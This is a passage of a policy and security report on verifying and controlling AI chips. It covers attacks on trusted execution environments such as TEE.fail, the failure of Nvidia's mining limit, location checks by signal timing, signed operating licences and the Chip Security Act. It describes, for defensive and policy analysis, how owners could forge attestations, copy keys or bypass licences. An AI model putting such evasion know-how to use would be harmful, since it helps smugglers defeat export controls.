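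Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs on a server with eight B200s with confidential computing on and off. With it on, running a finished model was 1% to 3% slower if they configured the software well, and 30% to 40% slower with some standard settings. Training was 10% to 13% slower. They attribute all of the training slowdown to encrypting the traffic between GPUs, which Nvidia had left unencrypted on Hopper for speed.

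That is expensive for a rule that applies to every large training run. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would ordinarily find a cost increase of 1% to 2% significant, and that the threshold would be 5% if a regulation required it. A regulator who needed only signed reports might not need the encryption, but without it, someone with access to the links between the GPUs could read or alter the data.

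### What the makers leave out

In the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe, the attacker may control the server's operating system, firmware and attached devices, watch and alter the traffic between the main processor and the GPU, install different GPU firmware, or pull the GPU out of the machine.

The threat model excludes attacks on availability, since whoever controls the server can always switch it off or block its messages. This is reasonable for a cloud customer, who would notice and go elsewhere, but it means that an owner can always prevent a chip from attesting. The threat model also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its wiring or memory, which Gu and colleagues say are difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

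Nvidia's scheme also inherits the exclusions of the Intel or AMD processor it depends on, which are wider than its own. A year before the attacks of 2025, Bellemare warned in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) that commercial trusted execution environments did not protect against physical attack. Bellemare was writing for cryptocurrency developers, some of whom relied on these processors in machines owned by strangers, much as a regulator would have to trust a chip in somebody else's data centre.

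### Reading a server's memory

A server's main memory sits on removable modules outside the processor. Intel and AMD encrypt what the processor stores there, but the encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted version. Someone watching the wires between the processor and memory can't read the data directly but can recognise a value they have seen before.

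Two teams published three attacks on these wires in 2025. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven, used an interposer that cost less than €50. It redirected memory addresses so that two led to the same place, which let the researchers extract secrets from protected memory. The software fixes that Intel and AMD had issued for an earlier attack of this type by the same team didn't stop it.

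WireTap, an attack disclosed on 30 September 2025, read memory traffic without altering it. It worked on Intel servers with the older DDR4 memory and required under $1,000 of equipment and less than 45 minutes, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The researchers obtained a signing key and used it to forge attestations that Intel's verification software accepted. They demonstrated the attack against four cryptocurrency networks.

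Four weeks later, the same team extended the method to the newer DDR5 memory in an attack called TEE.fail. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their set-up for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They also had to modify the server's operating system, a requirement that would stop a thief more often than an owner. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes.

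The researchers mainly targeted the key with which an Intel server certifies its own attestation keys. As in the timing attack on TPMs, they tried to recover k, a secret number used in making each signature. Anyone who learns k can work out the private key. The processor handles k a few bits at a time, looking up a table entry for each group of bits. By recognising the encrypted entries, the researchers could tell which ones the processor had read, and so work out k from a single signing operation.

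The server had the latest security updates, and Intel's system rated it as fully trusted. The researchers could use the server's key to certify their own attestation keys and sign any statement they liked, on any processor, with no protection running. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted keys belonging to a program inside a protected virtual machine, but they did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key.

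### What TEE.fail showed about Nvidia

In a relay attack, the researchers passed off a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, without breaking a GPU or extracting a key from one. The applications they were attacking, including a chatbot interface, accepted the attestation while the researchers ran GPU workloads without any protection.

The relay worked because the attackers could already forge the main processor's evidence. The software that links a GPU's report to a particular server runs inside the processor's protected environment, so if the report about that environment is false, the link can't be trusted.

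This is particularly damaging for proposals to prove what workload a chip ran. Petrie and Aarne mention two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that use trusted execution environments to produce a credible record of how a developer trained a model. Such a record would help an honest developer convince a sceptical customer. But a developer who wants to hide a training run owns the servers and could forge the processor's part of the record for less than the price of a single GPU.

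The damage to a check on the GPU's own identity is smaller. Each GPU has its own key, so a genuine GPU can't pass for a different one, and a verifier with a list of every chip sold could notice if two servers presented the same GPU. The owner would therefore still need a real, compliant GPU for each false claim.

A similar list of main processors would make forgery take more work, because an attacker could no longer use one server's key to produce attestations for thousands of servers. Suppose the owner of 100,000 GPUs, in servers of eight, had to extract a key from each server, and each extraction took 45 minutes of labour at $100 an hour. The labour would cost about $940,000, or only $9.40 per GPU.

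### How the vendors replied

Intel (2025) said that TEE.fail did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Neither company had ever promised to stop someone with an interposer, and their replies mean that a regulator can't count on the chipmakers to fix the problem.

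Intel told the researchers that an update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory. An older version of its technology for PCs resisted this kind of attack because the encryption changed with every write. Chuang and colleagues say Intel dropped this when it moved the technology to servers, so that it could protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds that Intel has discontinued the PC version, partly because of its performance, and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic.

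Some cryptocurrency projects have responded by checking that a server is in a trusted cloud company's data centre, or by accepting only processors known to be in secure places. This works when the cloud company is a neutral third party. It doesn't help a regulator who wants to use attestation to find out where a chip is, because the regulator would need to know that already to trust the attestation.

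An interposer can't reach the GPU's own memory in the same way, because Nvidia puts that memory inside the chip's package. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Blackwell encrypts this memory but the H100 doesn't. An attacker who opened an H100's package without ruining it would therefore find the data unencrypted.

### What researchers found in 2026

Gu and colleagues presented the final version of their study at a machine-learning conference in 2026. They described how the H100 attests and tested whether it protects everything passing between the GPU and the main processor.

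The GPU encrypted the contents of commands but left much of their metadata readable. Someone who controlled the server could see which commands were running and alter some of the markers that keep them in order, which might make the GPU repeat or skip a command. The researchers also read every address in a 16-megabyte control area that the host can reach. With confidential computing on, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values, and Nvidia hasn't said what most of those fields do.

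The researchers found leaks and weak points but no working bypass. They did not forge an attestation or run unsigned firmware. But they could not inspect Nvidia's closed-source software, so they had to guess how it protects the data and programs that customers send to the GPU. They reported everything they found to Nvidia.

The more serious result of 2026 concerned AMD's main processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server chips. They ran their own code on the chip's security processor by exploiting a flaw in how the chip decrypts firmware, then read the secret from the chip's fuses, which had weak access controls. The chip derives each attestation key from this secret and the firmware's version number, so anyone who has the secret can claim to be running patched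 firmware when they aren't.

These flaws are in AMD's Milan, a 2021 design, but Nvidia also stores its GPUs' secrets in fuses and relies on firmware to guard them. A key burned into the silicon is safe only if attackers can't make any code on the chip read it out.

A meter that counts a GPU's work would need better protection than the GPU's current counters have. The H100 already counts its operations and the data it moves, but Ansari rates these counters as the weakest basis for metering against an adversary, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. Asad and Grunseid also found that confidential computing disables Nvidia's profiling tools to stop them leaking a customer's data, so a regulator's meter would need a separate way to send its readings off the chip.

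### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has tried to restrict what owners do with a GPU, whereas attestation only reports on it. This attempt is the closest commercial precedent for an operating licence. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many gaming cards that gamers couldn't get them. Nvidia announced that its next card, the RTX 3060, would mine Ethereum at about half its normal speed. The driver would detect characteristics of the mining algorithm and slow the card down. Nvidia said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

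The card went on sale on 25 February 2021, and the limit failed in stages:

- **March 2021:** Nvidia released a test driver that removed the limit on some set-ups. It said the driver had accidentally included code for internal development and withdrew it, but people had already made copies.
- **May 2021:** Nvidia began selling revised RTX 3060s that needed a newer driver, so the leaked one was useless on them. It also extended the limit to new versions of its more powerful cards.
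- **August 2021:** A mining program called NBMiner recovered about 70% of a limited card's full speed.
- **May 2022:** The mining company NiceHash released software that recovered 100% on most limited cards, and NBMiner soon did the same.

Going from 50% to 70% increased a miner's output by two-fifths. Ethereum stopped using miners four months after the full bypass, so the limit no longer mattered.

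The leaked driver was entirely Nvidia's mistake. Signature checks couldn't have stopped it, because it was a genuine Nvidia driver. Anyone developing an operating licence will need test versions with the licence turned off, and each of these is a potential class break if the chips on sale will accept it. The developer could make test versions run only on specially marked chips. Fuses that block old firmware would also help, but only on chips whose owners install the update that blows the fuse.

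Nvidia lost other secrets in February 2022, when a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole company data and demanded that Nvidia remove the mining limit. The group leaked two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software, and criminals soon used them to sign malware. It isn't clear whether any of the stolen data helped the mining programs. A similar breach would be far more serious if the company kept its key for signing chip licences on a network the hackers could get into, as Sony's experience with the PlayStation 3 suggests.

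The mining programs ran on unmodified cards, so they presumably got past the limit by disguising their work, without changing the signed firmware. Any limit that depends on detecting a forbidden kind of work has this weakness, because the owner writes the program. A rule that let an AI chip run finished models but not train new ones would have it too. A licence that metered all work, whatever its purpose, would avoid it.

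Petrie and Aarne point out that a limit on a chip is harder to remove if it runs in firmware protected by secure boot than in ordinary software, which owners can easily modify or replace. They suggest that modified firmware could add an operating licence to existing AI chips, but warn that glitching could defeat the signature check on chips without protection against it.

### Set against phones and consoles

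| Measure | TEE.fail | Mining limit | Leaked Android factory key | Xbox One boot ROM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to first public break | About two years for the Intel servers tested | Under three weeks by accident, 14 months for a full bypass | Varies by key | 12 years |
| Devices affected | Several generations of Intel and AMD servers | Most limited cards | Any phone that someone uses the key to disguise | The 2013 model |
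| Fixed cost | Under $1,000 of equipment, plus research | Unknown | Sometimes only a download | About two years' work |
| Cost per further device | Minutes of work, or almost nothing if one key can vouch for many servers | A free download | Almost nothing until Google revokes the key | A cheap microcontroller and some soldering |
| Repair by update | None | None for the full bypass | Revocation | None |
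| What a verifier could notice | Nothing in the signature | Nvidia had no remote verifier | One key on too many phones | The console's model |

TEE.fail most resembles Huang's attack on the first Xbox, which also used cheap home-made equipment to read a bus that was supposed to be too hard to tap. Microsoft later designed the Xbox One, released in 2013, on the assumption that attackers could tap every pin. The servers used to attest today's AI chips are designed on a weaker assumption about what attackers can tap.

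The GPU itself has held up better than the servers around it, since none of these researchers extracted its fused key or got past its secure boot. But its record is short. Hopper reached customers in 2022, and the boot ROM flaws in Apple's chips took about eight years to become public. Nvidia also designed the original Switch's processor, whose boot ROM had a flaw that let owners take over the console.

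Motive probably explains part of the difference. Miners earned money from every extra calculation, and they restored their cards to full speed within 15 months. The TEE.fail team tested its attack on cryptocurrency services, one of which handles millions of dollars a month relying only on attestation. An owner of AI chips gains little by forging an Nvidia attestation, because use of the chips does not yet depend on one.

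## Applying the record to location checks and operating licences

Location checks and operating licences are the two mechanisms closest to use, and smugglers could afford to spend a lot on defeating them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. At $30,000 each, that many H100s would cost about $20 billion.

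### What a timed reply proves

A location check measures how long a chip takes to return a signed nonce to a landmark, a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km of the landmark. Light is about a third slower in glass fibre, so the limit is about 1,000 km if the signal travelled only through fibre. A regulator who wants to be certain should use 1,500 km, because a smuggler could send part of the signal by radio, which travels at almost the full speed of light.

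Suppose a landmark in Singapore checks a chip that a customer says is in the same city. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a signal needs at least 17 milliseconds for the round trip, and a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen. The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is only about 130 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in less than a millisecond to rule out a chip just across the border, and ordinary network delays could easily take longer than that.

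The measured delay includes the time the chip takes to sign. If signing and travel together take 100 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 15,000 km away, which rules out very little of the world. The regulator can't safely subtract the usual signing time, because an owner who found a way to sign faster could then keep the chip farther away than the check suggests. So the chip has to answer quickly, and the landmark should send many challenges and rely on the fastest reply. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has moved, since the reply may have taken an indirect route or been delayed by a busy network.

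Satellite navigation would be more precise than timed replies but is less suitable. GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The think tank IAPS, in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, considers timed replies precise enough for export controls, though much less precise than GPS.

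### How an owner could fake a location

An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look nearer. This defeats the relay that worked against Android attestation. If a computer in Singapore passes the challenge to a chip in Shenzhen, the reply still takes at least 17 milliseconds.

A copied attestation key defeats the check, because a computer left in Singapore can answer quickly for a chip in Shenzhen. One ordinary server could hold the keys of 10,000 chips and answer for all of them.

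How hard it is for an owner to extract a chip's keys depends on the method. Opening each chip, as Tarnovsky did with the Infineon chip, would be slow and would ruin some of the chips. A timing leak like the one in Intel's TPMs would expose the keys without anyone opening a case. The attack on Intel's TPMs needed only about 1,250 signatures, and an owner could easily collect that many, because location checks require chips to sign often and the owner can request as many signatures as the attack needs.

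The signature must also come from the GPU itself. If the landmark accepts a statement from the server's main processor about which GPUs the server contains, an owner could forge that statement with equipment costing under $1,000, as TEE.fail demonstrated.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a variation in which neighbouring systems check on one another. The checks show that the systems are still together, but not exactly where they are, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group. This makes it harder to remove a few servers from a large data centre, but does little if the whole order is going to China.

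The simplest way to evade a location check is not to answer it. A shell company can buy chips, ship them on and never connect them to the landmark. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. A location check wouldn't have stopped those chips working in Russia, but investigators could have used it to learn that thousands of chips sold to a drug company in India had never answered from there.

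Even that lead might come late. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that timed replies give little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A smuggler could claim for months that the chips were waiting for a building to be finished. The regulator would need to set a deadline for the first reply and a penalty for missing it. Otherwise, smugglers could avoid the check the way cheaters avoided EA's TPM requirement, by claiming an exemption meant for honest owners.

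### CSET's assessment

*Tracking AI Chips*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in September 2026, compared ways of locating chips by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It favoured a central system of timed replies, backed by physical inspections to follow up leads. It rated this combination as more robust than inventory software, video inspections, mail-in inspections or other ways of finding a chip's location. Timed replies also cost less than inspections and scale better.

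CSET expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a cost it calls "feasible but non-trivial". But it also warns that the checks have significant shortcomings, which it thinks have received too little attention. IAPS was more optimistic about cost, estimating in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The two assessments may cover different things, since CSET's system includes inspectors and an outside operator. Either way, the cost is probably small compared with $20 billion of smuggled chips, so the checks' effectiveness matters more than their cost.

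CSET would let each company choose its own method at first so that industry can test several. The Commerce Department's export bureau would decide later whether to mandate one. This would produce useful evidence, but a company planning to divert chips would presumably choose the weakest method available. Owners of modified Android phones similarly disguised new phones as old ones to get an easier check.

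CSET also wants a single body to know where every chip should be, even after several resales, and a certified third party to run the servers. A chipmaker running them would have a conflict of interest, because reporting a customer could cost it sales.

Inspections that only follow up leads would miss copied keys, because a server holding copied keys answers every challenge correctly and never produces a lead. Some inspections would therefore have to be random, and inspectors would have to match the serial numbers on the chips with the keys used to answer challenges.

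### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Reuters, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported in 2025 that Google already tracks the location of AI chips in its own data centres for security. Those checks show that tracking is practical on a large scale, though only with a willing owner.

Nvidia's version is Fleet Intelligence, free software that helps data-centre operators monitor their GPUs. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 and confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip is in, but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, the software uses the GPUs' confidential-computing features and doesn't rely on GPS.

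At first, customers could choose whether to install Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced stricter oversight of how customers use its technology. It will require the software at neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States, and will keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that its records feed audits by the export bureau. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Nvidia saying the tool will help with "possible smuggling and diversion", which goes further than what the company told Reuters a year earlier.

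The 100,000 GPUs are probably not the ones that matter most, since many of their owners volunteered for tracking. A smuggler's customer has no reason to install the software, and the new rule doesn't mention buyers other than neoclouds.

Nvidia described the tool to Tom's Hardware as a "customer-installed software agent", so part of it runs on a machine the customer controls. If Nvidia's servers rely on any data from the agent that the GPU hasn't signed, an owner could change that data, just as owners of rooted phones changed the data SafetyNet checked. Nvidia hasn't published enough detail to show how much the GPU signs.

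### How an offline licence works

A location check leaves a smuggled chip running, but an operating licence would eventually stop it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out a minimal design for existing chips. Each licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, with three pieces of information: the chip it is for, a licence number, and how many clock cycles the chip may run. (A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock.)

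Suppose chip A has already used licence 11, and its owner supplies licence 12, which allows 10^15 cycles.

1. The chip finishes its secure boot, so it should be running the manufacturer's firmware.
2. It checks the regulator's signature using a public key stored in that firmware. If the owner has changed 10^15 to 10^18, the signature no longer matches.
3. It checks that the licence is for chip A and that 12 is higher than the last number it used.
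4. It records the number 12 permanently and adds 10^15 cycles to its meter.
5. It counts down as it works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for licence 13.

At 1.5 billion cycles a second, this licence covers just under eight days of use. It has no expiry date, so owners could stockpile licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that before issuing more, the regulator should require a signed statement from the chip that it has used its old licences.

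The chip doesn't need a network connection. The owner can collect licences by email or through a website and carry them to the machine, which suits customers who keep their data centres offline.

The permanent record in step 4 limits how many licences a chip can use. Petrie suggests using spare fuses for the record, and a chip might have tens or hundreds of them. If each licence blows one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses can use only 100 licences in its lifetime, or one every 18 days for five years. The regulator could issue larger licences, but a chip loses whatever remains of its licence when it powers off. A chip that powers off once a week would run out of fuses in less than two years, however large its licences were.

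Petrie proposes an alternative for chips without secure permanent memory. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a nonce, a random number meant to be used only once, and the regulator signs a reply that covers that request. The chip then needs no fuses, but it can't start until the regulator answers. The scheme also fails if an owner can make the chip reuse a nonce. Sony reused a supposedly random number by mistake, without an attacker causing it.

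### Four ways to break the licence

Glitching could make the chip skip the signature check on its firmware and run a version without a meter. Petrie accepts that a licence delivered by firmware update is vulnerable to physical attack, but thinks such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. However, Jacob and colleagues' attack on AMD processors, published the year before, took at most three hours for each new device. At that rate, about 15 people could modify 10,000 AI chips in a year. Nvidia's GPUs may be much harder to attack, since the recent studies of them didn't get past secure boot.

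An owner could also restore old firmware or an old record of used licences. Fuses can block both, but only after the chip has installed the firmware with the licence check. Chips Nvidia has already sold lack that firmware, and the owners with the most to hide would refuse the update. Petrie suggests making updates a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Neither would persuade the owner of a smuggled chip, which probably has no valid warranty.

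If the chip keeps its record of used licences in ordinary flash memory, the owner can restore an old copy of that record and use the same licence again, much as Werling and colleagues did with PIN attempts on firmware TPMs. Signing or encrypting the record doesn't prevent this.

The licence runs out after a set number of clock cycles and contains no date, so the owner can't extend it by setting back the date, as with a trial version of a program. Slowing the whole chip doesn't help either, because each cycle still does the same amount of work. The owner has to make the meter miss cycles that the rest of the chip receives, for example by interfering with the wires that carry the clock signal. If the meter counted one cycle in ten, an eight-day licence would last 80 days. Petrie proposes comparing several clocks and cancelling the rest of the licence if they disagree. A regulator might also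 notice that a busy data centre was asking for surprisingly few licences.

Theft of the regulator's private signing key would do the most damage, because anyone who had it could sign valid licences for any chip. The matching public key is in the firmware, so each chip would keep accepting licences signed with the stolen key until its owner installed an update.

Petrie would require signatures from several regulators, such as two out of three, so that one stolen key isn't enough to forge a licence. This requirement doesn't protect the manufacturer's key for signing firmware. Anyone who obtained that key, or persuaded an employee to sign one altered version, could remove the licence check. Nvidia accidentally removed its own limit on cryptocurrency mining when it released a test driver.

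Petrie expected a prototype to take about three months and a sturdier version about six, and thought the changes would probably be simpler than those for the mining limit. Nvidia's description of one H100 model lists secure boot and protection against old firmware, so the necessary features may already exist.

### Enclosures

Many of the cheap attacks, from Huang's on the first Xbox to TEE.fail, required someone to reach the wires on a circuit board. An enclosure around the sensitive parts is meant to prevent this.

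A tamper-evident enclosure uses something hard to open and restore, such as a seal with a random pattern that the manufacturer photographs. It works only if an inspector later compares the seal with the photograph. A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts to tampering without an inspector. A common design wraps the electronics in a mesh of fine wires, monitors the current through it, and erases the keys if someone cuts or drills through the mesh.

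The monitor has to work while the chip is unplugged, since an attacker would otherwise disconnect the power first, so it usually needs a battery. When the battery runs down, the chip either disables itself, even if its owner has done nothing wrong, or loses its protection. AI chips also give off hundreds of watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let heat out without leaving a gap for a probe. Technicians would have to send the whole unit back for repairs that they now do on site.

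The enclosure must cover everything the check relies on. A mesh around the GPU alone wouldn't have stopped TEE.fail, which attacked the main processor's memory.

Petrie rates enclosures as of medium importance, below firmware checks and secure memory. That seems too low for chips held by hostile owners, since glitching can defeat even a flawless firmware check, as Gaasedelen's attack on the Xbox One showed. But a software update can't add an enclosure, so the ranking makes sense for a design meant to be ready within a year.

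### A checklist from earlier failures

The table lists what a regulator could require of either mechanism, with one earlier failure behind each requirement.

| Requirement | Earlier failure | What it wouldn't stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A unique key in each chip | Every early Xbox had the same secret key, so reading one console's key was enough for all | A flaw that exposes every chip's key |
| Short-lived certificates | Leaked Android factory keys kept working until Google found and revoked them | An owner who still controls the chip and can renew its certificate |
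| Protection against old firmware | Hackers put old, vulnerable software back on the Xbox 360 | Owners who never install the fix |
| Planned revocation | Sony couldn't easily reject the PlayStation 3's signing key without blocking games people had bought | A theft that nobody notices |
| Independent attack testing | A TPM from STMicroelectronics passed certification with a timing leak | Flaws that the testers also miss |
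| Enclosures and inspections | TEE.fail needed only a cheap board between a server's memory and its slot | Software flaws and stolen signing keys |

The first requirement is easy for AI chips to meet, because Nvidia already gives each GPU its own identity. Short-lived certificates suit location checks, because the chip has to be online for those anyway. They suit offline licences less well, because the chip checks the regulator's signature itself and may never contact a server.

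Planned revocation means deciding before the first sale how a chip will recover from a stolen key. A manufacturer could store several public keys in each chip and keep the matching private keys in different places. If thieves took one private key, the manufacturer could use the others to sign an order telling the chip to stop trusting it. An owner could still keep that order from reaching an offline chip, so the regulator might have to include it in the next licence.

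Petrie suggests paying researchers who privately report flaws. Chipmakers would fund the rewards if the law allows it, which would give them a reason to get the design right. The rewards would have to be large. Sony paid $50,000 for a PlayStation 5 flaw in September 2026, but a flaw that let 10,000 smuggled chips run without licences would unlock $300 million of hardware. Petrie also suggests relaxing export controls on chips in which nobody finds a serious flaw. That might encourage careful design, but it would also give chipmakers a reason to discourage thorough testing.

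### The Chip Security Act and industry's objection

The Chip Security Act is the most likely route to mandatory location checks in the United States. Foster and Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025, according to Fortune (2025). According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original version avoided anything resembling a compulsory kill switch, prohibited features that would disable a chip without due process, and left other measures, such as slowing chips down, for later study. An operating licence would therefore go well beyond that version.

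The version of the Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gave the Commerce Department more choice and extended the deadline for a first security mechanism from 180 days to a year. Rehman calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years, since the department would have two years to assess them and another two to require them. Chips would have to allow reliable checks only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the Act passes.

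The same version would require companies to report failed checks and signs of tampering, including attempts to fake a location. It allows "periodic" inspections as one way to comply, but Rehman argues that inspections should be unannounced, because an owner with advance notice could borrow the right number of chips for the day or move incriminating ones elsewhere.

By early December 2026 the Act and two other measures were close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed all three on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as calling the endorsement significant. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says that Scott's was the last approval needed to include the measures and that Congress might release the text within days.

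The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren summed up the Chip Security Act by saying any exported chip "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". But Faisal says the Commerce Department could require inventory monitoring instead of location tracking.

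The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says trade groups that doubt the tracking is feasible want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" first. It calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can validate a system worldwide without deploying it. It also says prototypes already run on H100s and that Nvidia has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

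According to Newsroom America, Foster told MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions. Foster's account is more believable because, two and a half weeks later, Nvidia decided to make its own tracking software compulsory for some customers.

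The industry's objection is therefore weak as a claim that chipmakers can't build a location check, but stronger if "feasible" means that the check must withstand owners who want to defeat it. A prototype in a cooperative laboratory doesn't test whether the check can withstand copied keys. Nvidia's representatives could honestly have told Foster that they could build the system, but that would not have been a promise that nobody would fool it. A fair trial would give outside teams a few hundred chips and pay them to make the chips appear to be in the wrong country.

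Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect.

### China's objections and the H20

China objected to tracking before any law required it. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export controls. Fortune reported that the regulators' statement cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking on exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A year later, when lawmakers moved to add the three bills to the defence bill, Beijing called the restrictions a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

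A timed reply reveals which chip answered and roughly how far away it is, much less than the word "backdoor" suggests. But a customer has to trust that the firmware does nothing else, and only Nvidia can sign that firmware. Letting outside experts inspect the code would help, if customers could also confirm that their chips run the version the experts inspected.

The complaint has more force against an operating licence, because the issuer can stop the chips by refusing to renew their licences. Petrie counts this as a benefit, since it would let regulators halt dangerous training in an emergency. But a foreign government that bought 100,000 licensed chips for its hospitals and armed forces would have to consider what would happen to them in a dispute with Washington. It might instead buy less capable chips that nobody else can switch off, and those would be outside the licensing system.

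## How far the record transfers to AI chips

Many of the attacks on phones, consoles and PCs would work on an AI chip that had the same flaw, because all these devices rely on secure boot, signatures and secret keys. But owners of AI chips have different resources and reasons for attacking them.

| Condition | Consumer device | AI chip | Effect on protecting AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker's resources | Hobbyists, modchip makers, cheat sellers | Smugglers, large companies, states | Harder |
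| Value of one device | Usually hundreds of dollars | Tens of thousands of dollars, or more on the black market | Harder |
| Number needed | Usually one per owner | Thousands for a large training run | Easier, if each chip needs physical work |
| Dependence on an online service | High for multiplayer games and banking | Low for a firm with its own data centre | Harder |
| Possibility of inspection | Almost none | Good in a known data centre | Easier, if owners declare their chips |
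| Ease of updates | Owners can refuse | Owners can refuse, but a licence could require updates | Slightly easier |
| Trust in whoever holds the keys | Most owners accept the manufacturer | Foreign governments may not accept Nvidia or Washington | Harder |

Soldering a modchip into a console takes an afternoon, but an AI developer would have to repeat the job on thousands of chips. The number varies widely. Petrie and Aarne note that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, while a frontier developer may use more than 100,000 chips.

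Petrie and Aarne suggest that each operating licence state the oldest firmware version it will work with. If licences lasted three months, an owner could put off a security fix for three months at most. Shorter licences would spread fixes faster but make more work for operators. However, the rule would have no effect on a chip whose owner has already broken the licence check.

How much people trust a manufacturer affects how hard they attack its hardware. A console owner who distrusts Sony can buy a different console, but a government that distrusts Nvidia can pay for an attack or build its own chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting three checking processors from different manufacturers, which would run the same instructions and outvote any one whose results differed. That might reassure two rival governments, though Petrie and Aarne warn that it could make it easier for one compromised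 processor to sabotage the chip.

### What a working chip is worth in China

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of an H100 at $40,000. Newer chips cost more, and far more in China. In June, TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the price of a server with Nvidia's B300 chips had more than doubled there in six months, from 4 million yuan (roughly $570,000). By late November, sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price, according to Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026).

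Such a server holds eight GPUs, so the top price is $425,000 per GPU, against $71,000 to $85,000 in the United States. Smugglers and middlemen have to cover their costs and risks out of the difference, which is at least $340,000. Asking prices can also change quickly. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) describes thousands of B300s reportedly coming up for sale after the US rule on remote access. Even so, the margin gives some idea of how much a smuggler could spend on unlocking each chip.

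Enforcement can increase that margin. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported that servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chips tripled in price to as much as $82,000 after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze. A location check that made smuggling harder would probably also raise prices, which would increase the reward for defeating the check.

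An attack that arrives late could still be worth a lot, because buyers are paying more even for chips that are five years old, such as the A100. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. If chips lost their value that quickly, a mechanism that lasted about eight years, as Apple's boot ROMs did, would be good enough, but the A100's price suggests that they hold their value longer.

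### Why states may outspend jailbreakers

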